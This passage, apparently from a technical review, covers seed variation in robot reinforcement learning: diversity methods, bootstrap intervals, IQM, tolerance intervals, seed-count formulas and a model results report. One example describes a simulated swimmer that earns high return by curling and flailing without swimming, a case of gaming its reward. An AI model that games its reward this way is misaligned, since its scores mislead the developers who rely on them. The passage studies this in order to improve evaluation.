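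One table of results shows the five policies of the cheetah under increasing force. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force on a joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | **−72** |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | **−84** |
| 300 | **−223** | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | **−284** | −1,196 | −670 |

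Policy 5 was the best in training and under a small force, but second worst under a force of 300. Policy 3 was the worst in training and the best under a force of 500. These figures are noisy, since policy 3 did better under a force of 500 than under 300. Still, they illustrate the weakness of choosing one policy in advance. A developer who ran a stress test with a force of 100 would have chosen policy 5, which scored far worse than policy 1 at 300.

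Trying out strategies is practical only if failures do little harm. A pushing robot can waste a few seconds on a bad attempt, but a humanoid that has to fall four times to find a safe gait may break before it finds one. The robot also has to measure its own return in the new conditions, which is harder without a simulator that provides the exact position of every object. And the conditions have to stay the same long enough for the result to be useful.

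The bonus may also produce the wrong kind of variety. A discriminator could tell five policies apart by the gripper's height before it touches the block, even though all five push the block with the housing. Later work tries to control which differences count. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), which uses SMERL for comparison, gives its version of the discriminator only selected features of the state and allows a continuous range of strategies instead of a fixed number. For a gripper, a developer could select the feature that records which part touches the block. Fu and colleagues learn strategies one after another, using the distances between states described earlier to keep each new strategy away from the old ones. For a fair comparison, they trained SMERL's single network for as many steps as all their separate policies combined, so using one network may reduce training less than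 it appears to.

### Consistency or variety?

QED and SMERL both use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but QED makes behaviour more uniform and SMERL makes it more varied, because they randomise different things. QED adds randomness to individual actions, which keeps every run near the same even-handed policy. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that varied actions don't necessarily produce varied movements, because a robot's body can turn them into very similar trajectories. SMERL picks a random number once per episode and rewards the policy for making the whole episode depend on it.

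Advocates of consistency are mainly concerned with development. If a developer changes the reward and the robot behaves differently after retraining, the cause might be the new reward or the new seed. Consistent runs make the effect of the change easier to see. They also make old safety tests more informative about a retrained policy, and people who work beside the robot don't have to learn new habits after each update. These benefits matter mostly when someone retrains. If a company copies one trained policy to a hundred robots, the robots already behave alike, whatever the training method.

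Advocates of keeping several strategies worry about unforeseen changes during use. Their case is strongest when failed attempts are harmless and the robot can tell whether it succeeded. It is weaker in safety-critical work, where a developer has to test five strategies instead of one, as well as the rule that switches between them.

Making runs agree and keeping several strategies don't strictly conflict, because consistency is measured between runs, while SMERL looks for different strategies within one run. A training method could, in principle, produce the same five strategies with every seed. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves open when developers should preserve differences between runs and when they should remove them.

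If a robot needs only one strategy, its developer could explore several early in the project and make runs agree later. Varied runs help the developer find the strategies the task allows and test them on low blocks, slippery tables and other conditions the robot may meet. Once the developer has chosen the fingertip strategy, contact rewards can specify it, and a method like QED can keep later versions close to the one that passed the tests. None of these studies has tested that sequence on a real robot.

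## How should variation between seeds be reported?

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, in two groups of five runs that differed only in their seeds. They used TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. A t-test, a standard test of whether two groups differ, gave p = 0.0016 for results averaged over the whole of training. If the groups had been labelled "old method" and "new method", readers would have seen convincing evidence of an improvement, even though both groups used the same method.

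Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of those splits the two groups will look very different by chance. The experiment shows that comparing five runs with five can mislead, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The warning still mattered because some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number.

Henderson and colleagues did not set a fixed number of runs as enough, but they suggested using the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty from the results themselves. A program draws at random from the runs' scores, with replacement, until it has as many scores as there were runs, then computes their mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means forms an interval for the true mean. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the algorithm TRPO averaged 2,965, with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076.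 DDPG averaged 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370, so its average was far less certain.

### Intervals and the interquartile mean

In 2021, most researchers still used three to ten runs per task, mainly because of the computing time required, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

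"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) tested how much a few runs can show by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and repeatedly drawing small sets of runs from the results. Papers on this benchmark usually averaged each game's scores over the runs and reported the median across games. That median varied so much between sets that a dependable comparison would have needed 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm that looked worse than another in the published scores may have been better.

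Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a confidence interval with every overall score. Their version of the bootstrap resamples runs separately for each game, so every resample includes every game. With ten runs per game, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, but with three runs they were too narrow.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of the results. With 26 games and ten runs per game, the IQM drops the lowest 65 and highest 65 of the 260 scores and averages the remaining 130. A few extreme scores can dominate the mean but not the IQM, which also varies less from sample to sample than the median.

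Another proposal was for everyone to use the same fixed seeds. Agarwal and colleagues reject this because it doesn't show how an algorithm would do with other seeds, and the chosen seeds might favour some algorithms.

### What a summary can hide

The interquartile mean (IQM) works best when it combines scores from many tasks. Some Atari games are so easy that every algorithm does well and others so hard that every algorithm fails, so leaving out the top and bottom quarters of scores makes a comparison clearer. On a single task, the IQM leaves out the worst training runs, which a developer may need to know about.

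Suppose you train 12 policies, each with a different seed, and nine succeed 95% of the time while the other three succeed 20% of the time. This could happen in the pushing task if the nine pushed with the fingertips, the other three pushed with the gripper's housing, and 80% of the test blocks were too low for the housing to touch.

| Summary of the 12 runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 76% |
| Median | 95% |
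| IQM | 95% |
| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation | 42% to 110% |
| 95% interval for the mean, from the t-distribution | 55% to 98% |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | 58% to 95% |
| Worst and best run | 20% and 95% |

None of the trained policies performs at the mean success rate, and the median and interquartile mean (IQM) don't reflect the three bad runs. The band of one standard deviation around the mean also excludes the bad runs, and it includes success rates above 100%. The interval for the IQM gives some indication of a problem, because some resamples contain more than three bad runs, which lowers their IQM.

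A plot of every run would show the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, which shows the share of runs above each score and would also reveal the groups. In this example, the profile would drop from 100% to 75% at a success rate of 20%, stay level, and fall to zero at 95%.

Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures with deep Q-learning in nearly every simple environment they tested. In a task where the agent has to walk past a cliff, some agents got stuck in a corner, and a few learned to jump off the cliff every time. The interquartile mean (IQM) could exclude all these agents from the result. Patterson and colleagues argue that the failures are part of how the algorithm behaves, so excluding them doesn't give a clearer picture of it.

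### The mean and the next run

More runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, so the interval for the mean narrows, but the runs still differ from each other as much as before. With 1,000 seeds in the same proportions as the 12 above, the 95% interval for the mean would be about 74% to 78%. None of the 1,000 policies would have a success rate in that range, and a policy trained with a new seed wouldn't either.

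*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) examines this confusion by training two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 seeds per task. Only about 32% of the sets of results were compatible with a bell curve. Others had a long tail or two separate peaks. On a task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and these runs fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean.

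One paper proposes reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a percentage of the task's full range of scores. It uses this measure to compare algorithms on 21 tasks. One of the algorithms is TD-MPC, which learns to predict the results of its actions and plans ahead.

| Algorithm | Average spread, all of training | Average spread, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
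| PPO | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% |

In their experiments with image classifiers, the spread was never more than 5%. The first column counts returns from all of training, so a run that learned slowly gets a low score even if it ended well. The second column shows that slow starts don't explain the spread. The table leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm did badly even in its better runs, because runs that all fail have similar scores and would make an algorithm look consistent.

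With few runs, the 5th percentile is little more than the worst result. A simple calculation then gives a rough range for the next run. If $n$ runs and the next one all come from the same training procedure, the next result is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that it falls between the lowest and the highest of the first $n$ is therefore

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

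apart from ties. This is 50% for three runs, 67% for five and 85% for 12. It takes 39 runs to reach 95%.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals when the behaviour of individual agents matters. Such an interval is meant to contain, with a chosen level of confidence, a chosen share of all the policies the procedure could produce. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, researchers need 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the worst run to the best covers at least 90% of future runs.

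The standard deviation is still useful because it measures how much runs vary, whereas the confidence interval measures how well the mean is known. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) makes this distinction and suggests reporting both where appropriate. For its 95% interval, the paper multiplies the standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs) by 1.96. That multiplier suits large samples, but for three runs the correct one is 4.3, so using 1.96 would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

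Even a correctly calculated interval can understate the variation between seeds when it is based on only a few runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the interval for the mean was wider with 20 seeds than with three. The first three runs had happened to give similar results, so the variation in later runs could not be seen from their interval.

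### Seeds and episodes

Testing each policy many times reduces only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of single episodes under one policy, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $n$ seeds and $m$ episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

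Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 between seeds ($\sigma_s$) and 0.5 between episodes of the same seed ($\sigma_e$), the latter being typical when the success rate is near 50%. Five seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of about 0.07. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give about 0.02, and the reported interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

| Design | Total episodes | Standard error |
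|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, 100 episodes each | 500 | 0.071 |
| 5 seeds, 1,000 episodes each | 5,000 | 0.067 |
| 20 seeds, 25 episodes each | 500 | 0.040 |
| 50 seeds, 10 episodes each | 500 | 0.031 |

Running ten times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 500 over 20 seeds cuts it by more than 40%. Too few episodes per policy exaggerate the differences between policies. With ten each, the measured success rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 instead of 0.15. Estimating the variance between seeds therefore requires subtracting the variance due to the limited number of episodes from the measured variance.

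*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* treats the training run as the unit of analysis, as Mendi and Bent do. It uses a statistical model to separate variation between runs from sampling noise, but only in experiments with at least eight runs.

The bootstrap can also account for both levels. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares training methods for language-model agents, resamples seeds with replacement and then resamples test items within each chosen seed. The paper describes its intervals as approximate because it had only three seeds. Resampling three seeds can produce only ten different combinations, and about one resample in nine consists of the same seed three times.

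Variation between episodes matters in its own right to whoever uses the finished policy. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, call a policy reproducible if it gets similar returns each time it is used under the same kind of noise. Their example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. Another robot that always makes a decent breakfast can have the same average return, but most people would prefer the reliable one.

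They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their own median. They then rank policies by a lower confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the average return, $\sigma_\pi$ is the MAD, and α is the weight given to consistency. Suppose one pushing policy averages −20 with a MAD of 1 and another averages −19 with a MAD of 4. With α = 0.5, the first scores −20.5 and the second −21, so the more consistent policy ranks higher.

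Flageat and colleagues tested each policy 256 times and repeated training with ten seeds, so they could report a MAD for each policy and an interval for the typical MAD across seeds. When they added noise to the actions of a simulated four-legged robot, the typical MAD was 108 for policies from one common algorithm and 119 for those from another.

The MAD can miss rare failures. If all the superb breakfasts in their example earned the same return, more than half of the returns would equal the median, so the MAD would be zero. The burnt eggs would lower the average but have no effect on the measure of spread. For a robot with rare, serious failures, the failure rate is more useful to report beside the average.

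### Seed and re-test variation on a real arm

On a physical robot, a policy can score differently in two tests because of chance, changes in the light or wear on the equipment. Researchers therefore have to test the same policy more than once to find out how much of the variation comes from the seed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* did this with the cheap robot arm described earlier. That study concerns imitation learning, but its design would also work for reinforcement learning.

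Each trained policy attempted the same ten arrangements of balls on the table. In 12 cases, the researcher tested a policy twice on all ten. The two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed, close to the roughly 44 expected if each attempt had succeeded independently at the policy's average rate. Two scores from ten attempts each therefore have to differ by about six successes, such as 2 and 8, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

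The study then compared the variation between policies from separate training runs with that between repeated tests of one policy. A value of 1 in the table is the variation that independent chance alone would produce.

| Type of policy | Variation between trained policies | Variation between repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 1.4 | Not tested |
| π0.5, a large pretrained model | 1.3 | 1.4 |
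| SmolVLA, a small pretrained model | 1.6 | Not tested |
| Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch | 3.0 | 2.2 |

For π0.5, separately trained policies varied no more than a single policy did across repeated tests, so there is no sign of a seed effect. With Diffusion Policy, separately trained policies varied much more, but so did repeated tests of the same policy. One policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and, six days later, in 2 of 10. If the researcher had tested each policy only once, all of this variation would have looked like an effect of the seed. The figure of 2.2 comes from few repeats and could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the seed alone may not explain the 3.0.

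Breaking the task into stages showed more than the success rate did. The four SmolVLA policies mentioned earlier clearly differed in how often the arm started to move. When it moved, they succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, which gives no evidence that they differed in how well the arm grasped.

Making many comparisons will also turn up some differences by chance. One ACT seed scored 7 out of 10 while the other three scored 10, which gives p = 0.049. But the study made 20 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one result at that level, and the paper claims no effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

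Scoring can also add errors. The operator knew which policy was on the robot and scored each attempt by hand. Joint and camera recordings later contradicted the score sheet in 27 of 1,340 attempts, and the corrections lowered successes from 473 to 463. An error rate of 2% is small overall, but one or two wrong scores matter in a test of ten attempts.

### How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. The textbook calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", and Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. They add that even 30 can be too few if the results are very uneven.

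To compare the average scores of two methods, one needs the standard deviation between seeds, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. A standard approximation for the number of seeds per method is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives figures that match this formula. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. For the pushing policies above, with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting even a 10-point gain would take 36 seeds per method.

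The guide warns against using the standard deviation of a single run's score over the course of training in this formula, because it doesn't measure how much the final scores of separate runs differ.

Finding a rare strategy is a different problem, because its effect on the average may be tiny. If a fraction $q$ of runs learn it, the chance that $n$ runs include no example is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, $n$ has to be at least

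$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Share of runs that learn the strategy | Chance that 5 seeds all miss it | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 99% | 1,497 |

A study with five seeds will probably miss a strategy that appears in a tenth of runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of deep Q-learning runs did very badly in a simple navigation task. A set of ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, and the algorithm would then look both better and more consistent than it is.

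*CRAX* found that on most tasks, running more than five seeds did little to narrow the interval for the mean. That is a good reason to stop at five if only the average matters, but it doesn't show that five seeds are enough to find out which strategies a task allows.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how common a strategy could be when no run uses it. If none of five runs uses the housing, the true share could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, because there is a 5% chance that five runs would all miss a strategy that common. With 50 runs, the limit falls to about 6%. For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

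*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports this kind of limit for success instead of strategy. It uses 50 seeds for each version of its method and gives an interval for the probability that a new seed will learn to reach the second phase of a task. When none of the 50 seeds did, the interval ran from 0% to 7.1%, slightly above the 6% limit because the paper uses a two-sided interval. When all 50 did, it ran from 92.9% to 100%. For a developer about to train one more policy, this interval is more useful than one for the average score.

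All these numbers are valid only if the tests and contact records can show which strategy a run learned. The share of runs that learned each strategy also applies only to one set-up, since longer fingers or a different starting pose could make a rare strategy common.

### A model report

The following report is invented. It covers ten pushing policies that differ only in their training seed. Each policy attempted 200 episodes under each condition, from the same starting positions. The developer classified each policy's strategy using contact records from ordinary episodes, before running the other tests.

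| Training seed | Strategy | 6 cm cubes, as in training | 3 cm blocks | 6 cm cubes on a rubbery table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fingertips | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | Housing | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Fingertips | 95% | 93% | 72% |
| 4 | Fingertips | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| 5 | Fingertips | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| 6 | None: never reaches the block | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | Fingertips | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| 8 | Fingertips | 96% | 95% | 92% |
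| 9 | Housing | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | Fingertips | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Of ten runs, seven learned to push with the fingertips, two learned to push with the housing, and one failed. A 95% interval for the share of runs that use the housing is 6% to 51%, so the report shouldn't claim that a fifth of all runs will use it.

The next thing to report is the success rate for each strategy. With 3 cm blocks, the fingertip policies succeeded in 92% to 96% of episodes and the housing policies in 0% to 1%. The average over all ten runs is 66%, which would mislead anyone planning to use one of these policies. On the rubbery table, the fingertip policies ranged from 72% to 93%. Seed 3 uses the same strategy as the others but succeeds less often, and a single average for the strategy would hide that difference.

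The failed run stays in the table because without it, the average with 6 cm cubes would rise from 86% to 96%, and readers wouldn't learn that training itself can fail. If a power cut had interrupted a run, the developer could start it again with the same seed and say so, but replacing a run because its result was poor is a form of selection.

Suppose the developer chose seed 4 for use on a real robot. The report should state that seed 4 was chosen from ten candidates because it had the highest score on the rubbery table, and that it then succeeded in 91% of 200 new episodes on the same table. The report should quote the new score because the original 93% was probably due in part to luck.

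Developers also need a rule for choosing which videos to publish. In one of Henderson and colleagues' tasks, a simulated swimmer could collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without really swimming. The learning curve looked like success, and only the recordings showed the problem. But a developer who publishes only the most impressive clip can hide as much as a learning curve does. A simple rule would be to publish the first two test episodes of every run and its first failure under each condition. If the rule is set before anyone watches the recordings, how a clip looks can't affect whether it is published.

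The report should also give the settings, software versions, hardware and length of training, and include a file with the result of every episode. Agarwal and colleagues published all the individual runs behind their analysis so that others could calculate different summaries from them. A later researcher interested in the worst tenth of policies would need more than an average and an interval.

### Cost and single large runs

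Researchers with a fixed budget have to decide how to divide it between training more policies and testing each one for longer. If training a policy costs as much as $C$ test episodes, the standard error is smallest when the number of episodes per policy is

$$m = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{C}$$

With the standard deviations used earlier (0.5 between episodes and 0.15 between seeds), and if training a policy takes the same resources as running 900 episodes ($C = 900$), each policy should be evaluated on 100 episodes. Any remaining resources should go into training more seeds. On a physical robot, where each episode takes someone's time, $C$ is smaller and so is the best number of episodes.

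Searching for rare strategies quickly takes too much compute to be practical. Peg insertion took Yin and colleagues about 40 GPU-hours per policy. At that rate, 29 seeds would need 1,160 GPU-hours and 1,497 seeds almost 60,000. In the small maze experiment described earlier, where a run took 40 minutes, 1,497 seeds would need only about 1,000 hours. This is one reason the best evidence about rare outcomes comes from very simple tasks.

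Faster computers may not solve the problem of too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it persists even with 40-year-old Atari games, and they expect researchers to use extra computing power for harder tasks instead of more runs. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their percentile measure is less useful for systems as expensive to train as large language models.

A single large run still shows that the training procedure can produce a policy with the observed abilities. Developers can also test that policy thoroughly, measuring its success rate, strategy and response to new conditions. If they will use only that policy and never retrain it, these measurements cover most of what they need to know about its reliability.

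One run provides very little evidence about what the next one would do. If it learned to push with the fingertips, up to 95% of other runs could still learn something else, by the same calculation that gave 45% for five seeds. One run also can't show that a new method is better than an old one, since the difference may come from the seed. A careful report would attribute a result of 90% to the run rather than to the method.

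A developer can supply some of the missing information by training several seeds with a smaller network or a shorter version of the task, and reporting how much the results vary. Applying that figure to the large run assumes that variation doesn't change with scale, and the report should state this assumption.

Another option is to branch the large run partway through. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* restores the complete state of a run, keeps the order of the training data, and changes only the random choices the model makes from then on. The branches take less compute than complete runs because they share the early part of training, and they show whether behaviour can still diverge after that point. But if the run settled on pushing with the housing before the first branch, every branch may do the same.
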